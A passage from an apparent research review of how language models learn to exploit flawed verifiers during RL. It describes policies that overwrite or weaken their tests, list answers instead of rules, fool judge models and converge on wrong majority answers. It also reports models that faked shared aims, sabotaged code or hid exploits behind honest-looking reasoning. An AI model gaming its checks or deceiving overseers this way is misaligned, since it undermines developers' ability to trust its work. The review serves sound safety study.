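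Liu and colleagues did not identify which shortcuts the policy used, so it is also unclear whether it learned to write more of these wrong patches or kept making errors it already made. In another of their runs, the policy looked up the official fix in the project's history, a trick that worked across many tasks. Its use of this trick rose from about 5% of attempts to 99% within 200 steps.

False positives are also harder to remove from longer tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 300 patches that had passed their tests during RL and found that 87 were wrong and 116 were undetermined. New tests caught only about a quarter of the wrong patches, mainly because about half came from tasks that had no new tests.

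## Coding tasks in which the model can rewrite or bypass its tests

A policy that can replace its tests or stop them from running can use the same trick on every exercise, unlike a policy that exploits gaps in a weak test suite. Several research groups have built coding tasks that allow this, and in most of them the policy eventually relies mostly on the exploit. How much coding skill it has learned by then varies a lot, depending on how often honest attempts succeed, on details of the training set-up, and on whether the model already knew the exploit.

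### Skill first on LeetCode problems

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, an interview-practice website for programmers. They ran GRPO for 400 steps, sampling 16 responses to each of 16 problems per step, with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for being valid Python and another 3 for passing every test.

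Because of the way the grader ran submitted code, a program could replace the function that ran the tests by defining its own function with the same name. The prompt mentioned the function's name but didn't point out that it could be replaced. A successful exploit earned the same reward as a right answer, so the policy had no extra incentive to cheat.

The exploit was rare at first, but it appeared often enough for the policy to sample it early in training. In an earlier version of the environment, the untrained model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of its responses, or about one attempt every four steps at 256 responses per step.

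Even so, the policy got better at programming first. It solved about 20% of the problems at the start of training and about 35% on average when exploitation broke out, which Wong and colleagues define as the point where exploits outnumber correct answers. Exploitation eventually broke out in all ten runs. In the earlier version, this took roughly 80 to 100 steps.

This is a fairly clear case of a policy learning some genuine skill before it learned the exploit, though about two thirds of its honest attempts still failed when it switched. Wong and colleagues also tested the trained models with the loophole closed. Learning the exploit had lowered accuracy there too, with a larger drop after training on harder problems.

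The habit of replacing the tests probably starts to spread before it appears in the exploit curve, because Wong and colleagues count a response as an exploit only if its solution is wrong. A correct solution that also replaces the tests counts as correct. In one experiment, they excluded every successful exploit from the policy updates. Exploitation still took over in four of ten runs, because training still rewarded correct solutions that replaced the tests. In the earlier version of the environment, 79% of the final responses to new problems were exploits, and another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the tests. A policy can therefore learn to replace the tests while its true reward is still rising, and later stop solving the problems.

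### Failed rewrites, honest attempts, then exploitation

Wu and Tang saw a different order in a very similar environment. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with about four and three billion parameters, for 200 steps on medium and hard LeetCode problems. The rewards were the same as in the Qwen runs. They chose models from late 2024, before developers routinely included RL with automatic verifiers in training, so that earlier RL could not have taught the models to exploit tests. The same three phases appeared with all five random seeds for both models:

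| Approximate steps | What the policy does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Often replaces the tests with checks that work | The policy's own solution fails the checks |
| 10–25 | Mostly tries to solve the problem | Few solutions are right |
| 25 onwards | Replaces the tests with ones that cannot fail | Exploitation takes over |

Wu and Tang describe the first phase as failed hacking. That description may be too strong, since a programmer checking a solution would also write tests that can fail. The policy may have been unlearning a harmless behavior that earned no reward. If so, exploitation began only around step 25.

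They also suggest that the honest attempts taught the policy what kind of output passes, which made its rewrites more effective. None of their experiments tests this. It could also be that the policy occasionally wrote a replacement test that didn't check anything, got the full reward for it, and wrote more of them.

After training, Wu and Tang measured how often the models exploited the tests when given access to them, and how many problems the models could solve without that access. The table compares models trained with and without access to the tests. HumanEval is another collection of short programming exercises.

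| Model | Access during training | Exploits when possible | LeetCode solved | HumanEval solved | MBPP solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% | 48.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% | 42.2% |

The models trained with access could solve hardly any LeetCode problems, but they solved most of the problems the other models could on HumanEval and MBPP. They had probably stopped making real attempts at the kind of problem they trained on, rather than forgotten how to program. A collapse in true reward can therefore make a policy's loss of skill look larger than it is.

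The models never got good at the problems, so these runs most closely fit the pattern of exploiting first, although the policy took some time to find a version of the exploit that worked.

### Exploitation comes sooner when honest reward is scarce

Wu and Tang suspected that the policy returned to rewriting the tests because honest attempts earned too little reward. When they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never returned to rewriting the tests. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of the new problems, still returned to rewriting them.

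Easier problems differ from harder ones in other ways, such as program length. To vary only the honest reward, Wu and Tang capped the number of right answers that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256 responses per step. Lower caps shortened the honest period and led to earlier exploitation in both models, including Phi-4-mini, which had stayed honest on the same problems without a cap.

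This is the most direct evidence that scarce reward for honest attempts makes exploitation start earlier. It doesn't show exactly how, because a cap both reduces how strongly the current update favours honest attempts and slows learning, so that fewer honest attempts succeed later.

Wong and colleagues also varied problem difficulty, using three training sets of the same size. The untrained model solved 20% of the problems in the hardest set and 49% in the easiest. Without a safeguard, exploitation took over in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest, where it came about 70 steps later on average.

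The evidence that easier problems delay exploitation is stronger than the evidence that they prevent it. Only four of the 20 runs, ten per set, avoided exploitation, and chance alone would put all four in the same set about 9% of the time. Still, when Wong and colleagues extended the runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps, the exploitation rates barely changed, so the runs that weren't exploiting the tests at step 400 don't seem to have been just slightly slower to start.

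Giving partial credit, with a reward proportional to the share of tests passed, delayed exploitation only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. This was the case even though a policy that rarely solved the whole problem could still earn something for honest work. The policy found the exploit just as early, but exploits took a bit longer to become common after the first one. Partial credit raised the average reward in each group, which lowered the advantage of the first 50 exploits.

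Onset can be divided into the time until the policy first samples a working exploit and the time until the exploit spreads. In these environments, the amount of reward from honest solutions seems to affect mostly the second, because an exploit stands out less in a group where other responses also earn reward.

### How much onset varies between runs

It is hard to tell from ten runs of one set-up how much the timing depends on the set-up. Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs with 33 recipes, each a combination of a starting model, an ordering of the training problems, and settings such as the learning rate. Most of the runs used the loophole from Wong and colleagues' environment and either the same four-billion-parameter model or a 0.6-billion-parameter version.

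Their threshold for onset, half of responses, differs slightly from Wong and colleagues' breakout point. They count even a correct solution as an exploit if the response replaces the tests with ones that are too weak, such as tests a placeholder program would pass. A run can therefore reach onset while many of its responses still solve the problem.

Runs with the same recipe often reached onset at quite different times. For each of eight recipes, Deng and colleagues ran the larger model ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 24% on average, and by 45% for one recipe, which put the problems most prone to exploitation last. A developer who runs a recipe once and sees no exploitation by step 100 has therefore learned little about when the next run will reach onset.

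The average prediction error would be a bit higher without one recipe whose error was exactly zero. That recipe had a lower learning rate, and probably none of its runs reached onset, since Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for any run that doesn't reach it. If so, slower updates can keep exploitation below half of responses for an entire run, although they may also slow honest learning.

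### Why initial frequency is a poor guide to onset

Deng and colleagues found that how often a model exploits the tests before training isn't enough to predict the onset of exploitation during training. One starting policy exploited the tests more often than another before training but took much longer to reach onset. Onset also shifted considerably when they kept the starting policy, and so the initial frequency, the same but changed the order of the problems, the number of responses or the learning rate.

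In a second loophole, the prompt included a few example tests and asked for the shortest possible program, and passing those examples was enough to earn full reward. Before training, the most common false positives were ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples. Programs that just listed the expected answers were much rarer but eventually dominated training, so here too initial frequency was a limited guide to what the model would learn.

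A likely reason is that each common error, like those Zhang found in MBPP, was specific to one problem, whereas copying the expected answers works on any problem that shows them.

Initial frequency is more useful for ruling an exploit out. *Reward hacking indicators*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, argues that a run is very unlikely to teach an exploit whose initial frequency is many orders of magnitude too low for the number of responses in the run. This frequency is hard to measure because many different texts can carry out the same exploit, and a search may miss most of them.

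### Simulating a run in advance

Deng and colleagues' alternative is SimHack, a small simulator that learns from a few completed runs how exploitation spreads. For each training problem, it tracks only the probabilities that a response is correct, an exploit, or something else. It does not use the model's weights.

A simulated step begins by drawing responses according to these probabilities. Suppose a problem starts with a 20% chance of a correct response and a 1% chance of an exploit, and a draw of 16 responses happens to contain three correct ones and one exploit. The simulator gives each outcome a weight similar to its GRPO advantage, which here is +1.73 for each of the four rewarded responses. It then updates the probabilities for all problems, not just the ones in the batch:

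$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ is the table of probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ is the batch of simulated responses, and $\odot$ multiplies the tables entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens whatever each problem's responses already tend to be. The term $\beta$ adds new tendencies, so an exploit rewarded on one problem can make exploits more likely on another where they were previously very rare. (The actual implementation applies the update to the logarithms of the odds and smooths it over several steps.)

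Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict onset in the larger model under each of the eight recipes. The median onset it predicted was off by 11%, less than half the error of a prediction based on five real runs with the same recipe. It also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67.

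The simulator performs this well without any representation of code, which suggests that onset depends largely on which behaviours get sampled and rewarded, and on how far each reward carries over to other problems. However, all eight recipes used the same loophole and pool of problems as the runs the simulator was fitted to, so it would probably be much less accurate for a new loophole.

### More responses and easy-first ordering

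Raising the number of responses per problem from 16 to 32 or 64 tended to make onset earlier. With more responses, the policy is more likely to sample a rare exploit at any given step. But onset is measured in training steps, and a step with 64 responses per problem uses four times as many responses as a step with 16. If an exploit takes over in half as many steps with 64, the policy has still sampled twice as many responses by then, so it's unclear whether sampling more makes exploitation worse for a fixed amount of computation.

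Starting with easy problems and moving on to harder ones also led to earlier exploitation than many other orderings. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems delay exploitation, but their problems were easier throughout, while an easy-first ordering uses the same problems as other orderings and leaves the hard ones for later. Deng and colleagues suggest that right answers become rare when the hard problems arrive, just as the policy has exploits available to compete with them. This explanation fits with Wu and Tang's caps on honest reward.

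Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to look for better orderings. They designed curricula by hand to delay exploitation, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and tested them in real training. They compared these with four simpler orderings, which were random, easy problems first, exploit-prone problems first, and exploit-prone problems last. On average, exploitation began 96.6% later with the selected curricula than with the simpler orderings. Across all eight orderings, the rank correlation between simulated and real onset was 0.79.

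The effect on skill was much smaller. Deng and colleagues measured clean accuracy, the share of responses that solve the problem without an exploit, before onset, as if training had stopped there. It was 4.7% higher in relative terms with the selected curricula than with the simpler orderings, which would be the difference between 35% and about 36.6%, for example. The gain was small even though the time before onset almost doubled, perhaps because honest learning had already slowed down by then. The comparison also can't separate the benefit of the simulator from the benefit of designing curricula with exploitation in mind.

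Deng and colleagues set out to predict onset and did not test whether skill comes first. Their results are consistent with the skill-first order that Wong and colleagues found with the same loophole. But the time before onset does not by itself measure how much the policy learned, because a run in which the policy never improved would still have an onset.

### Exploits the model knew before RL

In all of these experiments, the policy found the exploit during RL or already produced it occasionally. A model can also learn an exploit during an earlier stage of training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) studies this with a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 16 from 2, 3 and 10 (10 + 2 × 3). The model receives a puzzle file and a test file, and returns edited versions of both. It can cheat by weakening the test or by changing the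 puzzle to one it can solve. The training reward depends on the edited test, while the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models with RL alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the loophole. The other six improved at the puzzle, even though the loophole was available throughout.

They then primed models by fine-tuning them on worked solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model that sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Khalifa and colleagues kept every solution that passed its test, as a developer without access to the true reward would, so some of the cheating ended up in the data. About 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions, fewer than 200, contained an exploit.

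| Preparation before RL | Exploitation during RL | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Two of eight models | Levelled off in those two, rose in the others |
| Fine-tuning with 1.2% exploits | All models with seven or eight billion parameters except Llama-3.1-8B | Fell in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B as exploitation began |
| Fine-tuning with the exploits removed (Qwen2.5-7B) | Stayed near zero | Rose to about 0.78 |

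The primed models hardly ever exploited the test at the start of RL, but some began to do so within about 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached peak exploit rates of 80% to 90% during training. Fine-tuning on the same kind of data with the exploits removed did not have this effect, which shows that the examples of cheating were responsible.

Models also began exploiting tests earlier when a larger share of their fine-tuning data contained exploits. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained exploits. All three models started exploiting the test later with the 5% share than with the higher shares. Llama-3.2-3B's final exploit rate was around 80% with every share, so for that model the share affected only the timing. Qwen2.5-3B's final rate was about 19% with the 5% share and roughly 45% to 52% with the others.

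Priming also affected which exploit the policy used. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B weakened the test in almost every exploit. Qwen2.5-3B, which had no such examples, instead changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

The unprimed models that exploited their tests fit the skill-first order reasonably well, since they began exploiting when their true reward stopped rising. In the primed models, exploitation seemed to displace skill. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B had been producing correct solutions before they switched to exploits, and the run without exploits in the data suggests that Qwen2.5-7B still had a lot to learn. Early exposure to an exploit can therefore lead a policy to switch while it is still improving.

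### When RL fails to teach the exploit

Models with access to an exploit do not always learn it. Llama-3.1-8B did not, even after priming. In the same experiment, Qwen3-4B's exploitation rate stayed below 20%, although it learned to replace the tests in all of Wong and colleagues' runs on hard problems. A model's tendency to exploit its tests evidently depends on the task and the training settings, as well as on the model.

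EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an even stronger case. The researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier, and included hints that could let a model work out the exploit. They then tried many variations of RL, mainly on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, the models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the reward from the faulty verifiers and the reward from a secure verifier grew about five times more slowly than the reward the models earned. Part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty tests missed. Within the length of these runs, the models either learned to solve the problems before they learned to exploit the verifiers, or never learned to exploit them.

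EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models don't readily generalise a tendency to exploit from one problem to another. Fine-tuning experiments partly support this. After training on 13 types of exploit, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B both found about 35% of the exploits in 13 new types when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in less than 5%.

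But the variety of exploits probably matters too. The 26 types are spread over 750 problems, so each works on about 29 on average, whereas the trick in the LeetCode environment works on all 992. Variety can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also varied the mix of exploit types and still saw little exploitation.

### Priming and broader misalignment

Some experiments deliberately prime models to exploit their tests in order to study the consequences. The best known is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), which Wong and colleagues list among the studies that had to prime the model with prompts, fine-tuning or changes to the reward before it would exploit its tests. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Claude models that learned to exploit coding tasks in that study later pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated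 with malicious users and sabotaged code in unrelated settings. This is evidence that exploitation came before broader misalignment, but it does not show how much the models had learned about programming by then.

How a model learns about exploits may affect its later behavior. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* compares models that learn about exploits from the prompt with models fine-tuned on synthetic documents about them. The prompted models produced the more extreme examples of misalignment, but some of the fine-tuned models were misaligned more often. In runs with an added penalty, the models exploited the tests while their written reasoning described an honest solution, so anyone who relied on the reasoning alone to tell when exploitation began would have placed it too late.

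The design of experiments like these can also determine whether skill or exploitation appears first. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) either prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or fine-tuned it on about 56,000 documents that presented exploitation as compatible with good behaviour. It then trained the model on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. A correct program fails a test that expects the wrong output, so only an exploit can earn the reward. This is a sensible way to produce exploitation reliably, but it gives the policy little chance to show skill first.

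## Judges, rubrics and logic checkers exploited after many steps

A policy can also exploit a verifier without tampering with its code, by writing something that a judge model or a checking program wrongly accepts. In several experiments of this kind, verifier reward followed true reward, as measured by a second verifier, for hundreds of steps before the two diverged. Late divergence suggests that the policy learned genuine skill first, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the policy was still improving when exploitation began and whether the second verifier makes some of the same mistakes as the first.

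### A fine-tuned judge of mathematics answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with GRPO and a two-stage verifier. A program first compared the final answer with the answer key. A 1.5-billion-parameter language model then judged the answers the program had rejected, because some were correct but written in an unusual form. The program rarely accepts a wrong answer, so nearly all the false positives came from the language model.

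One judge was an off-the-shelf reasoning model, and another was the same model fine-tuned to give shorter, more focused verdicts. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on a fixed set of responses that the program had rejected. The share of correct responses it accepted rose from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%.

The researchers estimated true reward by sampling 1,000 training problems at each saved checkpoint and having GPT-4o grade the policy's responses. With the fine-tuned judge, verifier reward stayed close to this estimate until about step 450. Verifier reward then rose sharply, accuracy on six maths benchmarks dropped, and training eventually collapsed. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish.

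By then the policy had learned a lot. Its average benchmark accuracy rose from 39.8% before training to 58.1% at its best. The policy trained with the original judge, which it did not exploit, reached 58.3%, and a policy trained with the program alone reached 55.1%. This is one of the clearest cases of a policy learning genuine skill before exploiting the verifier. It may not have been learning much more by step 450, though, since the run without exploitation reached about the same accuracy.

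GPT-4o is a credible second verifier here. It agreed closely with two human graders on 200 responses, although those were ordinary attempts at the problems, not gibberish. A program graded the benchmarks, so the fall in benchmark accuracy doesn't depend on GPT-4o.

Fine-tuning made the judge generally easier to fool, even though it had become more accurate on ordinary responses. Huang and colleagues later tested both judges on wrong answers designed to trick them, and the fine-tuned judge accepted more of these answers in five of the six kinds of attack they highlight. For example, it accepted 29.5% of answers made up of empty symbols, compared with 23.6% for the original. The exception was gibberish, of which the fine-tuned judge accepted 10.6% and the original 20.8%. Because the original judge also accepted many wrong answers, chance may also have affected which policy sampled a working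 exploit. Two other judges, which give a verdict without reasoning first, accepted about 1% or less of the same kinds of answer.

### Listing labels instead of finding rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a program with a specific, known weakness as the verifier. Each problem describes some trains and their cars, and states which trains go east. The policy has to write a logical rule that explains the pattern, such as that a train goes east if it has a red car. The verifier runs the rule and tests whether every train in the problem gets the right label, so a policy can pass by writing that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on.

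The second verifier gives every train and car a new name and runs the same rule again. A rule about red cars still works, but one that lists train names does not.

Helff and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, for about 500 steps, with a maximum reward of 10. The checker's reward and the reward after renaming rose together until around step 250. After that, the first kept climbing while the second levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. When they trained the same model on the renamed problems instead, the gap stayed near zero.

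The control run shows that the weak checker caused the exploitation. It provides less evidence about what caused the plateau, because Helff and colleagues compare the gaps in the two runs, not the skill the two policies reached. The policy may have stopped improving because listing labels already earned the full reward, or it may have reached the hardest problems it could solve and then listed labels for the rest.

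Tests of finished models give some support to the second explanation. Across all the models Helff and colleagues tested, 458 of the 498 lists were answers to problems in the harder half of the difficulty scale. This fits the coding experiments, where policies turned to exploits sooner when honest attempts rarely earned a reward. Longer training also seems to matter. Olmo-3 32B listed labels on none of 1,000 problems, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same kind of training but more RL, did so on 13. Both solved 11% of the medium problems and 2% of the hard ones, so the extra RL had taught the model an exploit without making it better at medium or hard problems.

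Renaming catches any answer that refers to particular trains or cars, even one written to look like a rule. It would not catch a policy that lists a full description of each eastbound train, such as "a short red car followed by a long blue one", because such a list still passes after renaming even though it doesn't state the pattern. The reward after renaming is therefore an upper limit on how often the policy found real rules.

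### Eight planted biases

These two experiments each have a single exploited run, so they can't show why exploitation starts early or late. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies this question with CHERRL, an environment in which the experimenters choose the judge's weakness. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scores each response against a rubric, a written list of grading criteria. A second call to the same model checks the response for one habit the experimenters chose to reward, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds that habit. The score without the bonus serves as the true reward.

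The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B with each of four habits on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly a habit was associated with good responses in the first 60 steps. The last column shows the trained model's score on a benchmark for its task.

| Task | Habit that earns the bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Final benchmark score |
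|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Instructions | Friendly phrases | Never | | |
| Health | Friendly phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Health | Three-part format | Never | | |

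Suppose 10% of good responses and 17% of poor ones contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are then 0.10/0.90 = 0.11 among good responses and 0.17/0.83 = 0.20 among poor ones, so the odds ratio is about 0.54. A ratio above 1 would mean that good responses are more likely to contain self-praise.

Within each task, the policy exploited a habit earlier if it had a higher odds ratio, probably for the same reason as with the trigger phrases in the arithmetic experiments. Habits that tend to appear in good responses become more common as the policy improves, whereas training on the rubric score slows the spread of habits that appear mostly in poor responses. The pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

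There were only six runs, and the two lowest ratios both came from self-praise, so something else about self-praise could explain the delay. How often the policy produces a habit probably matters too. The experimenters suspect that the policy never exploited two of the habits because it hardly ever produced them on those tasks, and that it might have exploited them with more training.

Once exploitation began, how fast it spread depended on how hard the habit was to produce. In five of the six runs, the habit's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The three-part format spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, and a larger bonus did not speed it up. When the experimenters asked the untrained model for each habit, it produced the format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.

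The two self-praise runs were the last in their tasks to show exploitation, but they still finished with the lowest scores, well below the untrained model's 31.7 on instructions and 42.8 on health. The low odds ratio may explain both the delay and the low scores, because a policy that adopts a habit found mostly in poor responses is likely to write more poor responses.

These runs are also weaker evidence that skill comes first than the step numbers suggest. On instructions, training without a bonus raised the score only from 31.7 to 33.3, so there was little skill to gain in the 478 steps before the policy exploited self-praise. On health, the same training raised the score to 47.4, and the policies that exploited friendly phrases and particular words kept a small part of that gain.

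The true reward in CHERRL comes from the same model that awards the bonus, and that model could score some of the planted habits highly even without the bonus. Results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model chooses the better of two responses, make this a realistic concern. The instruction model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. The experimenters suggest that some exploits match the judging model's preferences.

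### Wrong credits from a weak rubric judge

Judges in ordinary use have many weaknesses at once, and the policy may start benefiting from them at the first step. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the judge, and the other pair used GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses, but its grades were not used in training.

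The researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked at the criteria that the training judge credited only at the later one. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Rises from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | Rises from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
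| Score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark | Peaks at 0.293 at step 200, then falls | Still rising at the last checkpoint (0.316) |

With the weak judge, the panel's score improved much less than the judge's and then levelled off. The timing is clearest on HealthBench, where by step 450 the policy had lost a quarter of the gain it had made by step 200.

Exploitation seems to have grown alongside skill rather than starting late. At the first comparison, 39% of the new credits in medicine and 63% in science were already wrong. The kinds of mistake also barely changed during training. The weak judge credited responses that met only part of a criterion, implied a point without making it, or merely touched on the right topic.

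The rise from 39% to 65% could also occur just because real improvement slowed. Suppose that 100 criteria are newly credited between two early checkpoints, 39 of them wrongly. If the policy later makes 39 wrong gains again but only 21 real ones, the wrong share is 39/60, or 65%. Mahmoud and colleagues report that training produces more of the same mistakes, so exploitation probably grew too, but the percentage combines the two effects.

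They repeated the medical runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The wrong share again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Each configuration was run only once, so it is hard to say how much the timing of the peak would vary between runs.

The panel catches mistakes in applying the rubric but not problems the rubric leaves out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and very little penalizes errors or padding. After medical training with the strong judge, the three judge models using the rubric preferred the trained policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models compared responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's responses as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

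By this broader standard, even the run that looked healthy ended with worse responses than it started with. The comparison doesn't show when the decline began, so we can't tell whether there was real improvement early on. But it does show that whether skill was still growing can depend on how skill is defined.

### Rewarding the majority answer

A policy can also be its own verifier, by treating the most common answer among its responses as correct. The false positives are then the most common answers that are wrong. True reward is easy to measure if the experimenters hold back a real answer key, which the policy can't exploit.

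He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base this way on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, its accuracy on three competition benchmarks matched and sometimes exceeded that of a policy trained with the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of responses that received the right reward in one such run fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

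Part of the early improvement follows from the way the reward works. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. He and colleagues analyse training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and show that the best policy for the current reward gives that answer with probability

$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

If the policy reaches this optimum in each round and $e^{1/\beta} = 2$, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, 84% and 91%. Real updates move only part of the way toward it. In a test on single problems, one problem's majority answer rose from 12.7% to 99.8% of responses in 50 steps.

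Suppose a policy solves each of ten problems 40% of the time. The right answer is its most common answer on seven problems, and a wrong answer is slightly more common on the other three. By the end of training, the policy gives its most common answer every time, so true reward rises from 40% to 70% and verifier reward rises to 100%. The policy has become more consistent without learning to solve anything it couldn't solve before. When He and colleagues trained on 25 problems one at a time with a related reward for confidence, training didn't change whether the policy's preferred answer was right on 22 of them.

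In this example, true reward rises and then levels off without falling. A fall seems to require interactions between problems. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) argues that every problem reinforces a change that shifts all answers in the same way, such as a preference for a certain value or format. Such a preference can therefore grow faster than a change that affects only one problem and is reinforced only there, whether or not the preference has anything to do with the right answers.

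The results with smaller training sets fit this explanation. He et al. trained for 600 steps on sets of different sizes. With 32 or 128 problems, the policy remained stable, but with 512 or more, its true reward fell while its verifier reward rose. Even training on 32 problems whose majority answers were almost all wrong did no lasting harm, and it improved accuracy on two benchmarks. The policy seems to have learned the wrong answers to those problems without changing much else.

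The timing depended heavily on the model. In the most stable settings He et al. found, the collapse came after around 1,000 steps. In other experiments, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200 and Llama-3.1-8B by step 40. A version of the Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning kept giving mostly correct rewards for the whole run. He et al. attribute the difference to how often a model's confident answers are right before training. If most are right, becoming more confident helps for longer.

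Other rewards based on the policy's own confidence failed in more obvious ways. Rewarding the total probability of a response led to very short answers, because each added word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition.

Exploitation can also subside when a policy supplies its own reward. He et al. had Qwen3 base models solve arithmetic puzzles and then check their own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. The checks became less accurate around step 200, then recovered. The researchers interpret the drop as the policy trying to exploit its own checker. True reward rose throughout, so a short period of exploitation doesn't always stop a policy from learning.

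### Judges that fail early, and judges that fail together

Some policies exploit a judge before they have had much time to learn. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts on maths answers. Five of ten runs collapsed, mostly because the policy settled on empty responses within about 170 steps. With another judge, which accepted generic openings to a chain of reasoning, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In a third case, the experimenters scored whole responses with a model built to score individual reasoning steps, and the policy's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 71% to 31%.

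Exploits like these work on every problem, so they can spread quickly. The five runs that didn't collapse suggest that chance plays a large part in when, or whether, this happens. The opening brace in the run by Huang and colleagues was just as simple but took about 450 steps to appear. That run doesn't show that judges are generally safe for the first few hundred steps, and step counts from different experiments are only roughly comparable.

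The opposite problem is exploitation that the second verifier misses. Gupta and Joshi report on a study that trained policies against two kinds of judges and measured the results with a stronger "gold" judge. Policies exploited the judges that gave immediate verdicts, at every size. With judges that reasoned first, the gold judge's scores also rose, but only because the policy's responses fooled the gold judge too. The policy also won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by a language model. From the two reward curves alone, the policy would have appeared to learn the skill and never exploit the verifier.

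Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. Another study in the survey found that nine leading models made such similar mistakes that together they amounted to about two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel may have the same weakness, which they acknowledge they can't rule out. The evidence for late onset is therefore strongest where true reward came from an answer key or a program. Where it came from another language model, exploitation may have started earlier than the curves suggest.

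## What decides whether solving or exploiting comes first

Exploitation took over from about step 25 in Wu and Tang's runs and from about step 450 with the fine-tuned mathematics judge, while in Zhang's runs it never grew. Much of this range could come from differences in how common the exploit is before training and how much more often it earns reward than an honest attempt does. A small model, not fitted to data from these runs, illustrates how these two factors combine.

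### A model with two strategies

For every prompt, the policy either makes an honest attempt, which earns the reward with probability $s$, or uses an exploit, which earns it with probability $e$. Honest attempts earn the reward only if they are right, and the exploit never solves the task. Let $x$ be the share of responses that use the exploit. Each strategy grows in proportion to how far its average reward exceeds the policy's overall average. The overall average is the same for both, so it cancels out of the comparison:

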